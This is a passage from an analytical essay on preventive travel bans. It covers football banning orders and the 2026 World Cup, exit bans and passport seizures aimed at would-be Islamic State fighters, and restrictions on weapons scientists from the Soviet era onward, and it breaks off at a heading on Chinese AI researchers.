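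The judges held that the proceedings were civil, but that magistrates had to apply a standard of proof "hard to distinguish from the criminal" one because an order seriously restricted freedom. The police had to prove past conduct to that standard, and the conduct had to make it reasonable to conclude that the person would probably take part in football violence if left free. The magistrates' court in Derby had used a weaker test, but the Court of Appeal upheld the orders, saying that the profiles would have met the stricter one.

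Pearson (2002), in *A Cure Worse than the Disease?*, doubts that they would have. One entry recorded Gough leaving a stadium with three other men, and another recorded Smith sitting in a corner of the ground. The strongest evidence placed both in a group called the Derby Lunatic Fringe, which sometimes fought rival gangs, but the judgment mentioned no specific crime by either man. The judges attached particular weight to a sighting of Smith in Charleroi after the disorder, when Belgian police had penned him in with about 1,500 other England supporters. (Stott and Pearson later wrote that Smith had never travelled abroad to watch his club or England, which is hard to square with that entry.)

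Pearson also asks why the police do not simply prosecute, since a conviction would bring a ban anyway and an order should fail unless they can prove violence to a nearly criminal standard. Kate Hoey, then sports minister, had said in 1999 that the power was needed for organisers who "cleverly manage not to be where they may be arrested". A pattern over several matches may show that a man contributes to disorder without proving a particular offence, which leaves some room for orders where a prosecution would fail. But sightings of him with troublemakers fall well short of the proof the court said it required. Most orders do not raise this difficulty because they follow a conviction. By November 2005 courts had made more than 3,700 orders after convictions and 550 on complaint.

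### The 2026 World Cup

Before the 2026 World Cup, the Home Office barred 2,318 people from travelling to the United States, Canada and Mexico, the host countries, according to Sky News' *At least 2,300 football 'thugs' banned from World Cup by UK* (2026). It told 1,984 of them to surrender their UK passports by 2 June, and the police were to keep the passports until the final on 19 July. Police cannot make anyone hand over a foreign passport, but the travel ban still applies to people who hold one. These figures exclude Scotland, which has its own system.

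Football Ground Guide's *UK police hunt 114 banned England supporters who ignored passport orders* (2026) reported that 114 banned supporters had still not surrendered their passports shortly before England's first match on 17 June. About 94 per cent of those told to surrender a passport had complied, a far higher rate than any colonial governor achieved. The police set out to arrest the rest and gave their details to the American authorities.

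If American border officers can turn away 114 named people, they could presumably turn away all 2,318, and nobody would have to give up a passport for seven weeks. Under the least-intrusive rule, the government would need to explain why a list of names is not enough. It has a better answer when the host is France or Germany, because a supporter can enter Europe's passport-free Schengen area through another member country, whose border officers may not have the list, and then usually travel on to the match without a further check.

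No official total of British arrests in North America seems to be public. Police in Arlington, Texas, made six arrests at England's match against Croatia, none of British nationals, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Mark Roberts, the chief constable who leads on football policing in Britain, said that 40,000 fans had mixed in Miami without trouble when England played Norway. *Anglická polícia chváli amerických fanúšikov*, on the news site Sportnet, reports his praise alongside police figures of more than 500 incidents and 100 arrests during celebrations at home.

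Police recorded 2,322 football-related incidents in the United Kingdom over the whole tournament, including 384 reports of domestic abuse, according to International Business Times UK's *World Cup Domestic Abuse Reports Hit Record 384* (2026). They made 391 arrests. Mint's *Why did domestic abuse reach record high in UK during tournament games?* (2026) gives a similar number of incidents, 2,345, for the European Championship held in 2021, and Roberts blamed alcohol and late pub hours for this year's. The couple of thousand banned people are also a tiny part of the audience in pubs and living rooms, so these figures are weak evidence that the bans led men to fight at home instead of abroad.

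### Do the orders prevent violence?

Arrests at major tournaments fell sharply after 2000. Police arrested 965 England supporters at Euro 2000 and 53 at Euro 2004 in Portugal. Sky Sports' *Over 2,300 England fans banned from travelling to USA, Canada and Mexico* (2026) lists seven arrests of British supporters at the 2010 World Cup, thirteen in 2014, three in 2018 and none in 2022. The Home Office said in 2018 that football-related arrests had fallen to an all-time low since the new orders began.

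The 965 arrests are a poor measure of English violence. In Brussels, police fired tear gas into a bar after minor disorder and arrested everyone who came out. Only one of all those arrested at the tournament was charged. The later World Cups were also in South Africa, Brazil, Russia and Qatar, which are expensive to reach, and no more than 14,000 British supporters went to any of them. Arrests also don't fall consistently as the number of orders rises. Courts had imposed 2,403 orders by the 2004 tournament, while only 1,308 people were under one before the Qatar World Cup.

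Domestic figures are not much more helpful. Brunskill (2026), in *Almost 1-in-5 "football arrests" are watching on TV, not at the match*, reports that arrests fell by 2 per cent in the 2025–26 season, to around four per 100,000 people attending, but almost a fifth of those arrested were not at a match. Lowerson, in a thesis on banning orders, calls the Home Office's arrest statistics unreliable.

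Stott and Pearson think that policing explains more of the change than the bans do. They argue that when police charge or gas a whole crowd, peaceful supporters come to see the police as a common enemy and feel justified in fighting back. When officers are friendly and target only those causing trouble, other supporters tend to restrain the troublemakers. At Euro 2000, "known hooligans" were in Eindhoven for England's match against Portugal, but Dutch police kept a low profile and arrested only six England supporters, none for violence. Almost all the other arrests of England supporters were in Belgium.

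A study by the Dutch police academy compared policing across that tournament's host cities. Where the authorities expected little trouble, there was about twice as much disorder under heavy policing as under light policing. The style of policing made no significant difference where they expected more trouble.

In Portugal in 2004, two national police forces, the PSP and the GNR, handled England supporters differently. The PSP used a low-profile approach based on research by Stott and his Dutch colleague Otto Adang. Its areas had no major disorder, and it charged one England supporter with a violent offence. The GNR used more traditional riot control in the resort of Albufeira, where England supporters rioted on two consecutive nights. The banning orders applied equally in both forces' areas, so they cannot explain the difference.

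This is good evidence that policing matters, but it is not as clean as an experiment, because Stott helped design the method he was assessing and a beach resort at night differs from a host city in more than its police force. Stott and Pearson also argue, less convincingly, that known hooligans do not typically cause riots, since only 30 of the 965 people arrested at Euro 2000 were known to police as hooligans. But if Belgian police were arresting everyone in a bar, the arrests are poor evidence of who started the violence.

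The violence in Marseille in June 2016, during the European Championship, is difficult for both supporters and critics of banning orders. Orders were in force, yet England supporters fought with police and local youths for days around the match against Russia. French prosecutors blamed the worst attacks on about 150 well-prepared Russians. English courts could not keep those men at home, and stopping English troublemakers from travelling does little good if the attackers come from elsewhere. AFP's *Over 1,000 England hooligans blocked from Russia trip* (2018) nevertheless presented the next round of passport surrenders as easing fears of a repeat. Marseille also counts against explaining riots by policing alone, because the theory behind the orders predicts that some groups will travel in order to attack people.

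The orders probably prevent some violence, but less than the Home Office suggests. Stott and Pearson accept that keeping determined troublemakers at home reduces tension and may lead foreign police to treat the remaining supporters more gently. A better test would be to follow people whose orders expire just before a tournament, as more than 300 orders did before the 2006 World Cup, and count how many travel and get into trouble.

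### A mild restriction that has grown

The burden on the supporter is modest, even if the benefit is too, and this is the mildest of the seven cases. The prediction covers only the next match or tournament. It concerns a named adult and rests, at least in principle, on something he did within the past ten years, so he can dispute the evidence in court and then appeal. If the court is wrong, he misses some football and needs permission to go on holiday during a tournament, which is a smaller loss than that of a would-be emigrant, who might lose the chance to live in another country.

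The requirement to predict future harm before banning a convicted supporter has weakened over time. In 2008 the High Court held that a judge making a banning order after a conviction could give great weight to deterrence, even if the incident was isolated, according to New Law Journal's *R (White) v Crown Court at Blackfriars* (2008). The judge still needed strong grounds for thinking that the person was prone to hooliganism. In 2022 Parliament removed the requirement that the court expect an order made after a conviction to help prevent violence or disorder. Under the *Football Spectators Act 1989*, the court now has to consider only whether such an order would be unjust.

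The list of offences has also grown, and now includes drug possession, online hate crime and ticket touting. By June 2025 there were 2,439 orders in force, the most since the 2012–13 season, and a writer in the Law Gazette complained that courts were treating fleeting, non-violent behaviour too seriously. Selling tickets illegally is little evidence that someone will be violent abroad, so when a court takes a tout's passport, the ban is closer to an extra punishment than to a judgment about what he will do.

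## Would-be foreign fighters stopped at the border

A supporter under a football banning order surrenders his passport until the tournament ends. From 2014, governments used similar powers against people they expected to join the Islamic State, an armed group that had declared a caliphate across parts of Syria and Iraq that June. Officials predicted that these volunteers would kill people in Syria and Iraq, and that some would return home, trained and hardened, to carry out attacks.

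The two predictions concern different victims. A man who intends to die fighting outside Mosul endangers Iraqis but not anyone in Lyon, so a government concerned only with safety at home has a reason to let him go. Many governments did so until 2015, hoping the volunteers would never return. According to *Frustrated Foreign Fighters* (Byman 2017), Tunisia treated the Syrian war as a "safety valve" for getting rid of discontented Islamists, and more than 7,000 Tunisians left to fight for the Islamic State.

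### Resolution 2178

The UN Security Council rejected that approach on 24 September 2014 in a unanimous vote at a summit chaired by the American president, Barack Obama (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism*, 2014). Its *Resolution 2178* (2014) defines foreign terrorist fighters as people who travel to a state other than their own to commit, plan or prepare terrorist acts, or to give or receive terrorist training.

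The preamble to UN Security Council Resolution 2178 (2014) warns that foreign terrorist fighters make conflicts more intense, longer and harder to resolve, and that they may also threaten the countries they came from. The human rights lawyer Duffy (2019) points out in *Foreign Terrorist Fighters* that the Council was not mainly concerned with what fighters would do on their return. Public debate in Europe, however, soon focused mainly on the danger from returning fighters.

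The resolution obliges every state to make it a serious crime to travel, or try to travel, for these purposes, and to pay for or organise someone else's journey. States must also use border controls and controls on travel documents to stop terrorists from moving. The Council encouraged them to use evidence, not discriminatory stereotypes, to assess the risk travellers pose. It did not say how much evidence would justify stopping someone from leaving.

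It did not define terrorism either. Duffy argues that the resulting national laws are so vague that they apply to people far removed from violence. In October 2015 Denmark confiscated the passport of a woman who wanted to join the Peshmerga, Kurdish forces fighting the Islamic State (Wittendorp, de Bont and colleagues, 2017, *Measures against jihadist foreign fighters*). Danish law allowed this if police had reason to suspect that someone's activities abroad might threaten national security or public order. The decision lasted a year, and the person could appeal.

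Laws against attempted travel impose criminal punishment, but their purpose is preventive, since the would-be traveller has not yet hurt anyone. The accused gets a criminal trial, in which prosecutors must prove what he meant to do at his destination. A one-way ticket to Turkey does little to prove that intent, so several states added measures that required less evidence.

### Exit bans in France and passport seizures in Britain

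France introduced an exit ban in November 2014. The law, quoted in a ruling by the Conseil constitutionnel (the country's constitutional court), lets the interior minister ban a French citizen from leaving if there are "serious reasons to think" that he plans to take part in terrorism abroad, or that he plans to go to an area where terrorist groups operate, in conditions likely to make him a danger to public safety when he returns. The minister must give written reasons. A ban lasts up to six months, and renewals can extend it to two years.

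In its case for the bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that people who left would learn to fight, absorb the group's ideas and bring both home. It said the state had to be able to stop some citizens from leaving because every French citizen has the right to come back. This argument uses the right to return as a reason to limit the right to leave, although the Universal Declaration protects both in the same sentence. The government also cited international public order, which covers harm done abroad. The French law thus avoids a difficulty for the English judges who upheld football bans in 2002, who had felt unable to use the safety of foreigners as a justification.

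One deputy objected in the Assemblée nationale that the ban would take away people's freedom of movement on mere suspicion. The Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, upheld the law on 14 October 2015 in a case brought by a man it called Omar K., according to its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2015-490 QPC du 14 octobre 2015* (2015).

Wittendorp and colleagues report that the minister had imposed 308 bans by April 2016. People challenged 56 of them, but only seven challenges were admissible, and four succeeded. The evidence may have been sound in nearly every case, but people may also have found it hard to disprove a suspicion about their plans.

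Britain tries to stop would-be fighters mainly by refusing them passports or taking their passports away. The home secretary can refuse or withdraw a passport under the royal prerogative, an executive power that does not depend on a statute, and did so 61 times between April 2013 and December 2015. The *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* added a faster power that lets police at ports take a traveller's documents if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that he is leaving to become involved in terrorism abroad. Police used it 24 times in its first year.

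The police can keep seized travel documents for 14 days while they investigate, and a court can extend this to 30, according to the UK government's *Temporary Seizure of Travel Documents*. Legal aid is available for the extension hearing. A briefing by the immigration lawyers' association ILPA (2015) describes an opposition amendment that would have let travellers challenge in court the evidence for the original seizure. The British power is more like a delay than a ban, because the police need another legal basis to keep someone in the country after 30 days.

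Some people left despite these measures. French judges placed Sami Amimour under supervision in October 2012 to stop him from travelling. He apparently told officials that he had lost his passport, and they issued a new one by mistake. He reached Syria, and in November 2015 he took part in the attacks on Paris. Hassan M. travelled from Germany to Syria in 2014 on a false identity card, or possibly on his brother's.

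### How many came back to attack

The best-known estimate of the danger from returning fighters predates the Islamic State. Hegghammer (2013), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, studied jihadists from North America, western Europe and Australia between 1990 and 2010. He listed 106 attacks and foiled plots in those regions and identified 401 people involved. Using public sources, he found that at least 107 of them had previously fought or trained abroad.

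Hegghammer then needed to know how many people had gone abroad, which was much harder to establish because no government had counted them consistently. He collected 55 estimates by intelligence officials, journalists, academics and militants, and deliberately chose low totals. An FBI official had spoken of 1,000 to 2,000 American fighters in the 1990s, for instance, but Hegghammer counted 100. His total came to 945. Dividing 107 by 945 gives about one in nine.

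Hegghammer treated one in nine as the maximum share of foreign fighters who came back to attack. The same 55 observations could support a total of 7,500 fighters, which would put the share at about one in seventy. Some of the foiled plots may not have been real, which would also lower the share, but some plotters had probably been abroad without any journalist finding out, which would raise it. Even at one in nine, a government that stopped everyone to prevent attacks at home would mostly be stopping people who would not have attacked. He also noted that a rate this high would make foreign fighting one of the strongest known predictors of involvement in terrorism at home, far better than nationality or income.

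Plots that included returnees were more dangerous. Of the 49 plots with at least one veteran of a foreign conflict, 29 per cent reached the point of attack and 16 per cent killed someone, compared with 18 and 7 per cent of plots without a veteran. These percentages rest on few cases (eight deadly plots with a veteran and four without), and a group may assign its veterans to its best-prepared plots. But other researchers found a similar pattern in different data.

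Hardly any of the 107 seem to have left planning to attack at home. Two said they had gone abroad to train for such an attack, while 45 said they had wanted to join a foreign insurgency. The Hamburg cell, which helped carry out the attacks of 11 September 2001, went to Afghanistan to prepare for war in Chechnya, and al-Qaeda recruited its members after they arrived. Even honest answers at the airport would not have revealed a plan to attack the United States, because they did not yet have one.

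This is an argument for stopping people early, before a group like al-Qaeda can recruit them. Hegghammer concluded nearly the opposite. He thought that prosecuting all volunteers as future domestic terrorists would prevent little, because so few would ever attack at home, and that governments should watch those who came back. His reasoning is sound if attacks at home are the only harm that matters.

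### The Islamic State's volunteers

Between 35,000 and 40,000 foreigners travelled to Syria and Iraq, far more than went to any of the earlier wars. The rate peaked at about 2,000 a month. *The return of foreign fighters to EU soil* (Scherrer, Isaksson and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that between 3,922 and 4,294 of them came from the European Union, and that around 30 per cent of those had returned by 2016.

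If Hegghammer's rate had held, about 450 of the Europeans would have come back to attack. Byman thought each volunteer was probably less dangerous than in earlier wars, but that there would be enough returnees to create a serious problem. In November 2015, nine attackers killed 130 people in Paris. Seven of the nine had returned from the Middle East.

In *Foreign Fighter Returnees*, David Malet and Rachel Hayes assembled data on 230 jihadists who had returned to Western countries. Among those who tried to attack, the median gap between return and attempt was four months, and most attempts came within a year. In an American University news item of the same name about the article, Malet says that few returnees did anything, and that the threat drops sharply after six months and almost disappears after two years. He concludes that jailing returnees does not work and that long-term surveillance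 may be unnecessary.

Malet's further claim that there is "no such thing as a 'sleeper cell'" is too strong. Someone who came home a year before the data ended had only a year to attack, so the slowest plots could be missing from the data. Outside this Western sample, some Arab volunteers from the Afghan war of the 1980s were planning attacks on American targets well over a decade later. But if the danger is concentrated in the first months, a government can watch returnees closely for a limited time, which burdens them and the police much less than indefinite restrictions.

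### Martin Couture-Rouleau

One objection to a travel ban is that it keeps a potentially violent person at home and makes them angrier. Canada had such a case within a month of Resolution 2178.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police began investigating Martin Couture-Rouleau, a 25-year-old from Quebec, in June 2014 because of his Facebook posts. In July they arrested him as he tried to fly to Turkey, according to CTV News' *Suspect in Quebec attack on soldiers was arrested in July*. Prosecutors decided there was too little evidence that he meant to join terrorists, so the police released him but seized his passport. They stayed in touch with his family and asked the imam of his mosque to help change his mind. When officers met him again on 9 October, he suggested that he wanted to turn his life around, and the police stopped monitoring him.

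On 20 October Couture-Rouleau drove his car into two soldiers in a shopping-centre car park in Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, near Montreal. One of them, Warrant Officer Patrice Vincent, died. Couture-Rouleau called the emergency services to claim responsibility and led police on a four-kilometre chase. After his car went into a ditch, he ran at an officer with a knife, and police shot him dead.

Before the attack on soldiers in Quebec, officers could not arrest the attacker for "having radical thoughts", said Superintendent Martine Fontaine, who led the RCMP's national security work in the province (CTV News, *RCMP say they couldn't prevent attack on soldiers in Quebec*). Sitting in a parked car was not a crime either. He was one of about 90 suspected extremists the force was monitoring in Canada.

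Vincent may have died because Canada took Couture-Rouleau's passport. But the Islamic State began its campaign of attacks in the West in September, between the seizure and the killing, and Couture-Rouleau might have answered that call even if he had still had his passport. On the other hand, if the police had let him fly in July, he would probably have been in Syria by September.

### People who were stopped

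In Europe, people who had tried and failed to go abroad to fight were behind at least 25 plots between January 2014 and June 2019, involving 32 people. Eight of the plots led to attacks, which injured 18 people and killed seven. Five of the dead were victims of Rakhmat Akilov, who drove a stolen lorry into shoppers in Stockholm. The others were a priest in Normandy and a French woman whose son strangled her after she stopped him from leaving for Syria.

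Seven of the 32 carried out attacks, or had their plots foiled, within three months of their failed journey. One of them, Moussa Coulibaly, stabbed three soldiers in Nice five days after Turkey stopped him on his way to Syria on 29 January 2015. More than a third of the plots involved only knives or other blades.

In at least one case, the link between a travel ban and a domestic plot is fairly direct. Hakim Marnissi had twice failed to reach Syria when France barred him from leaving in February 2015. A French member of the Islamic State whom he knew online then urged him to strike in France instead, and he bought knives to attack sailors or soldiers at a naval base. The ban had displaced the threat from Syria to France, though police contained it by arresting him that November.

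The European figures are little help in estimating how often displacement happens, because they count only people linked to a plot. They leave out the hundreds who were stopped and then went back to their jobs. Without the total number of people stopped, it is impossible to tell whether 32 plotters is a large or small share.

Belgian authorities had prevented 99 people from reaching Syria, by one estimate. At least two plots by people who had failed to leave later came to light. If each plot involved one or two of the 99, roughly 2 to 4 per cent of those stopped went on to plot at home. The numbers come from different sources and may not match exactly, but the true share is unlikely to be anywhere near half.

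Americans who tried and failed to become foreign fighters seem to have been more likely to plot at home than those who went. Byman cites data from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, in which 60 per cent of those who failed to go took part in a plot at home, compared with 28 per cent of those who had returned from fighting abroad. The gap may be even wider, because the 28 per cent leaves out everyone who died abroad or stayed there. If only 30 per cent came back, as in Europe, then about 8 per cent of all who left would have plotted at home.

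However, neither percentage reliably measures risk. Someone who reaches Syria may become known through a video, a relative or a border record even if he does nothing after his return, while those who never get there are likely to become known mainly because police arrest them, often for a plot. The data are therefore most likely to miss people who quietly give up, which pushes the 60 per cent upwards.

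Undercover policing may further increase how often frustrated travellers are recorded as domestic plotters. Hegghammer describes two Americans, Farooque Ahmed and Mohamed Osman Mohamud, who first wanted to fight abroad and whom FBI informants then drew into plots at home. Informants were involved in 62 per cent of the prosecutions in the fifty most prominent American terrorism cases of that decade. A frustrated traveller caught in an FBI sting can be counted as a plotter even though he might never have planned an attack by himself.

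Hegghammer's own data suggest a smaller effect. Of the 294 people in his study who plotted at home without having fought abroad, at least 13 (about 4 per cent) had first wanted to leave but found it too difficult. The true number is probably higher, because most plotters' earlier intentions are unknown. The percentage is also a share of plotters, so it does not measure how many obstructed people went on to plot.

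A failed journey at least brings a person to the attention of the police, and Byman thinks a wish to travel is a useful sign of intent. Police foiled or plotters abandoned most of the 25 European plots, but 32 per cent still led to an attack, compared with 23 per cent in Hegghammer's older and broader sample. Simple attacks with a knife or car are hard to detect even when the attacker is already known. Couture-Rouleau's case suggests that police need to do more than seize a passport, and that a force with 90 suspects may not be able to.

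### Harm at home and harm abroad

Most assessments of travel bans focus on the safety of the country imposing them. On that measure alone, the case for bans would be weak, because they stop a few people who would have returned to attack, provoke a few others to attack immediately, and restrict many who would have done neither.

Counting Syrian and Iraqi victims changes the result. France and Germany had imposed about 500 bans by April 2016. If one in fifty of those people would otherwise have killed one person each in Syria or Iraq, the bans saved ten lives. That is more than the seven people whom stopped travellers are known to have killed across Europe in five and a half years. One in fifty is a modest guess for people whom officials suspected of wanting to join an army that massacred prisoners and enslaved thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq.

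The calculation assumes that the bans worked, but sometimes they did not. In 2009 Mohammed Emwazi, a young man from west London, set out to join a militant group in Somalia. Tanzanian authorities arrested him and sent him home. Three years later he reached Syria, where he beheaded hostages on camera and became known as "Jihadi John".

It also assumes that the Islamic State could not replace the volunteers it lost. Ordinary gunmen were probably easy to replace, because most of its fighters were local, but suicide bombers were harder to replace. At one point after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, foreigners carried out more than 90 per cent of the suicide bombings there, so keeping foreigners out may have prevented attacks that few Iraqis were willing to make.

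Some of the travellers would not have killed anyone. Duffy cites UN research which found that not everyone went to Syria to fight, let alone to commit atrocities, and that few meant to become terrorists at home. She argues that a state must therefore assess each person's risk individually and let a court review the decision. She is right, and the predicted harm to people abroad does not weaken this requirement, though the assessment should include that harm.

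Governments have a political incentive to count in full the harm people do at home after being stopped from leaving, and to ignore the harm prevented abroad. When a man under a travel ban kills a soldier in Quebec, the victim is known and the government has to answer questions. Nobody can identify an Iraqi who is alive because a volunteer never left Marseille, and that Iraqi can't vote in France. Tunisia's safety valve followed the same logic.

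### The threat since the caliphate fell

The flow of foreign fighters into Syria and Iraq fell to about 500 people a month in 2016 and fewer than a dozen by 2020. Travel restrictions helped, but so did the war, because by 2019 the Islamic State had lost all the territory where volunteers had hoped to live. The two effects are hard to separate.

The powers have outlasted the emergency. Britain can still seize passports at the border, as the current text of *Seizure of passports etc from persons suspected of involvement in terrorism* shows. The threat has become smaller and more scattered. In September 2025 about 11,550 foreigners were fighting for Islamic State groups in five conflict zones, many of them from neighbouring countries. The branch in Somalia grew from about 300 fighters in 2023 to 1,600 by early 2025. Ethiopians made up its largest foreign contingent, and passport checks in Paris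 or London do not stop them from crossing into Somalia.

Returnees now carry out few attacks in the West. Sympathisers who have never been to a war zone carry out most of them. Since mid-2014, people who tried to reach a war zone and failed have carried out about one in ten of these "inspired" attacks.

Abdisatar Ahmed Hassan, a 22-year-old from Minneapolis, tried twice in December 2024 to travel to Somalia, according to American prosecutors. After failing both times, he reposted Islamic State videos that called for killings and shared clips of hands holding a knife and the group's flag. The authorities arrested him in February 2025 and charged him with supporting the group's Somali branch, based on his attempts to join it. Canadian prosecutors had let Couture-Rouleau go because they had too little evidence that he was trying to do the same.

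## Scientists who know how to build weapons

A man who wants to fight for the Islamic State has to reach the war before he can hurt anyone in it, while a weapons scientist can do great harm abroad without hurting anyone himself, by teaching a foreign government what he knows. To justify keeping the scientist at home, officials have to predict both his choices and those of the government he might work for.

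The Soviet Union refused to let people with secret knowledge emigrate. After it collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to do civilian work at home. More recently, China has limited foreign travel by leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), though its officials seem to worry at least as much about losing valuable technology as about anyone getting hurt.

### Soviet refusals

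Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to emigrate, and officials could refuse one because the applicant knew state secrets. Many of those refused were Jews who wanted to move to Israel, and they became known as refuseniks. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer who had worked on air defence, applied in 1970 and could not leave until 1987. The mathematician Naum Meiman had done classified calculations in the 1950s, and officials were still citing them as a reason to refuse him in the 1980s, before he left in 1988.

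Slepak and Meiman had at least done secret work. Ida Nudel, an economist, waited sixteen years to emigrate after officials claimed that she might have overheard secrets at her workplace. Officials also refused relatives of people with security clearances permission to leave. They rarely said what the secret was or when it would expire, so applicants could hardly argue that it was out of date.

The government had other reasons to refuse. Applicants often lost their jobs, which discouraged others from applying, and refusals kept trained people in the country. Emigration also rose and fell with US-Soviet relations. About 51,000 Jews left in 1979 and fewer than 1,000 in 1984. The number of would-be emigrants who knew secrets cannot have changed nearly as much in five years, so concern about those secrets does not explain the fall.

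### The European Court on state secrets

Most of the Soviet refusals would have broken the UN Human Rights Committee's later rule that a state cannot stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The rule could still allow a ban on a scientist who has, for example, already agreed to sell what he knows.

Russia kept a shorter version of the Soviet rule. Under a 1996 law, officials could refuse someone a passport for five years after he last had access to secrets, and could extend this to ten. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) that such a refusal had violated the right to leave of Bartik, who had worked for a state corporation that developed space devices. According to a summary of the Court's earlier decision to hear the case, *Bartik v. Russia (dec.)* (2004), the last of his three secrecy undertakings, signed in 1994, did not limit foreign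 travel. He got his passport in 2001.

The Court reasoned mainly that a person can pass on confidential information in many ways without going abroad or even meeting anyone, a point it recalled in a later case, *Berkovich and Others v. Russia*. A travel ban therefore does little to stop someone who is willing to reveal a secret.

A Russian military court gave a different argument in 2005 when it upheld the refusal of a passport to Soltysyak, who had learned secrets during his military service. It noted that he had not been given access to them against his will and had received a pay rise for it. Consent is probably the best defence of the Russian rule. But an employee who accepts money to keep a secret has promised silence, and the state can still prosecute him if he breaks that promise. The European Court ruled for Soltysyak in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011). According to the legal database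 Lexploria, officials had stopped both men from travelling privately solely because of their past access to secrets.

The rule looks even weaker in Berkovich's case. His employer had sent him abroad for work even though he knew state secrets, because it needed him for the task and had nobody suitable who knew less. The judgment, as published on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, quotes this explanation from the Russian proceedings. Russia's Supreme Court still upheld the refusal to let him travel privately, and he did not get a passport until April 2009.

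The Court's reasoning is more convincing for secrets than for skills. A scientist can email a missile's range, but may need months in a foreign laboratory to teach people how to machine a part or keep a dangerous microbe alive. Keeping the scientist at home could therefore make such skills harder to pass on.

### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the main worry about emigrants was their skills. Western governments feared that scientists who had designed nuclear or biological weapons would take better-paid jobs in Iran or North Korea. Russia cut state funding for science by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, according to a study from the National Academies Press. The fear was reasonable, since in late 1992 Russian security officers stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were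 about to fly to North Korea.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to make such offers less tempting. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, such as developing vaccines or treating radioactive waste, and the centre paid them to do the work in their own institutes. The centre could not fund weapons research. By 2011 it had supported more than 2,700 projects with over $850 million, as WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reports. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 on all its efforts to stop Soviet weapons expertise from spreading, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*.

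The grants left scientists free to leave, so the centre did not have to decide which of them were dangerous. If it paid someone who would never have gone to Iran, it wasted some money but restricted nobody, and the project might still produce a vaccine.

However, a grant did not stop an institute from taking other clients. In 2008 Congress learned that some institutes receiving American money were also working on Iran's nuclear programme, including the power plant at Bushehr, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2011). Russian officials had long complained about the centre's tax-free status. President Dmitri Medvedev announced in 2010 that Russia would withdraw, and it later set 2015 as the date.

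### What the scientists said they would do

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tried to find out whether the grants worked. Ball was an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied.

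In a 2004 lecture summarised in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball reported that 21 per cent of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 per cent among those who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among those who had not. The two groups were the same size, so the overall figure should be about 18.5 per cent. Missing answers may explain the difference. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go.

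Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the survey cannot establish this by itself because the grants were not given out at random. Scientists who win Western money probably have friends in the West and better prospects at home, and may have had little interest in Iran to begin with. The best comparison would be with the roughly 70 people who applied and failed, since they wanted Western money too, but the 25 per cent figure combines them with people who never applied. One result does support Ball and Gerber. The conference version of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that Russian grants made no difference to scientists' willingness to go, so the explanation is not simply that good scientists win grants and stay in Russia.

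The survey also had a conflict of interest, because the State Department programme that supported the science centre paid for it to evaluate the programme's own work. Scientists who depended on Western grants had an obvious reason to tell Western researchers that they would never work for North Korea.

The sample left out many of the scientists who mattered most, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, refused to let the survey's researchers into its institutes. A security clearance shows how much harm someone could do, but among the scientists surveyed, those who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go abroad than the others. Most respondents nevertheless approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

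### Who actually left

Respondents who said they would consider a job in Iran were not necessarily close to moving there. A respondent might have been complaining about his salary or thinking of a civilian university post. But someone who had already made a deal with North Korea would probably have lied.

Known cases are much rarer than the survey suggests. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser as saying that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, who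 had directed a laboratory at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work.

Laboratory officials in Russia and Ukraine told American auditors in 2007 that there was little danger of scientists moving to such countries, and that the grants had mainly helped them keep staff who would otherwise have gone to the United States or other advanced countries. If so, part of a programme against weapons proliferation was preventing brain drain instead. These accounts would miss secret departures, but somebody would probably have noticed if thousands of people had gone. If Russia had barred everyone who gave Ball and Gerber the worrying answer, nearly all of them would have been false positives.

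A low base rate is less reassuring for weapons scientists than for football supporters, because one scientist can do so much damage. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left the Netherlands with stolen designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. He helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Dutch police could easily have justified stopping him at the airport. They would have had grounds specific to him, since his employer had already moved him away from sensitive work.

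Khan's case does not justify a general ban on people like him. The National Academies Press study warned that "one or two" people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage. But Fuchs, a physicist, gave the Soviet Union details of the first atomic bombs while he was working in the United States and Britain, so an exit ban would not have stopped him.

Scientists can also teach their skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that in the former Soviet states, the training of foreign specialists had become a greater danger than emigration. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. A government that keeps its scientists in but lets foreign students visit them may move the transfer of knowledge to its own classrooms.

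### Chinese AI researchers

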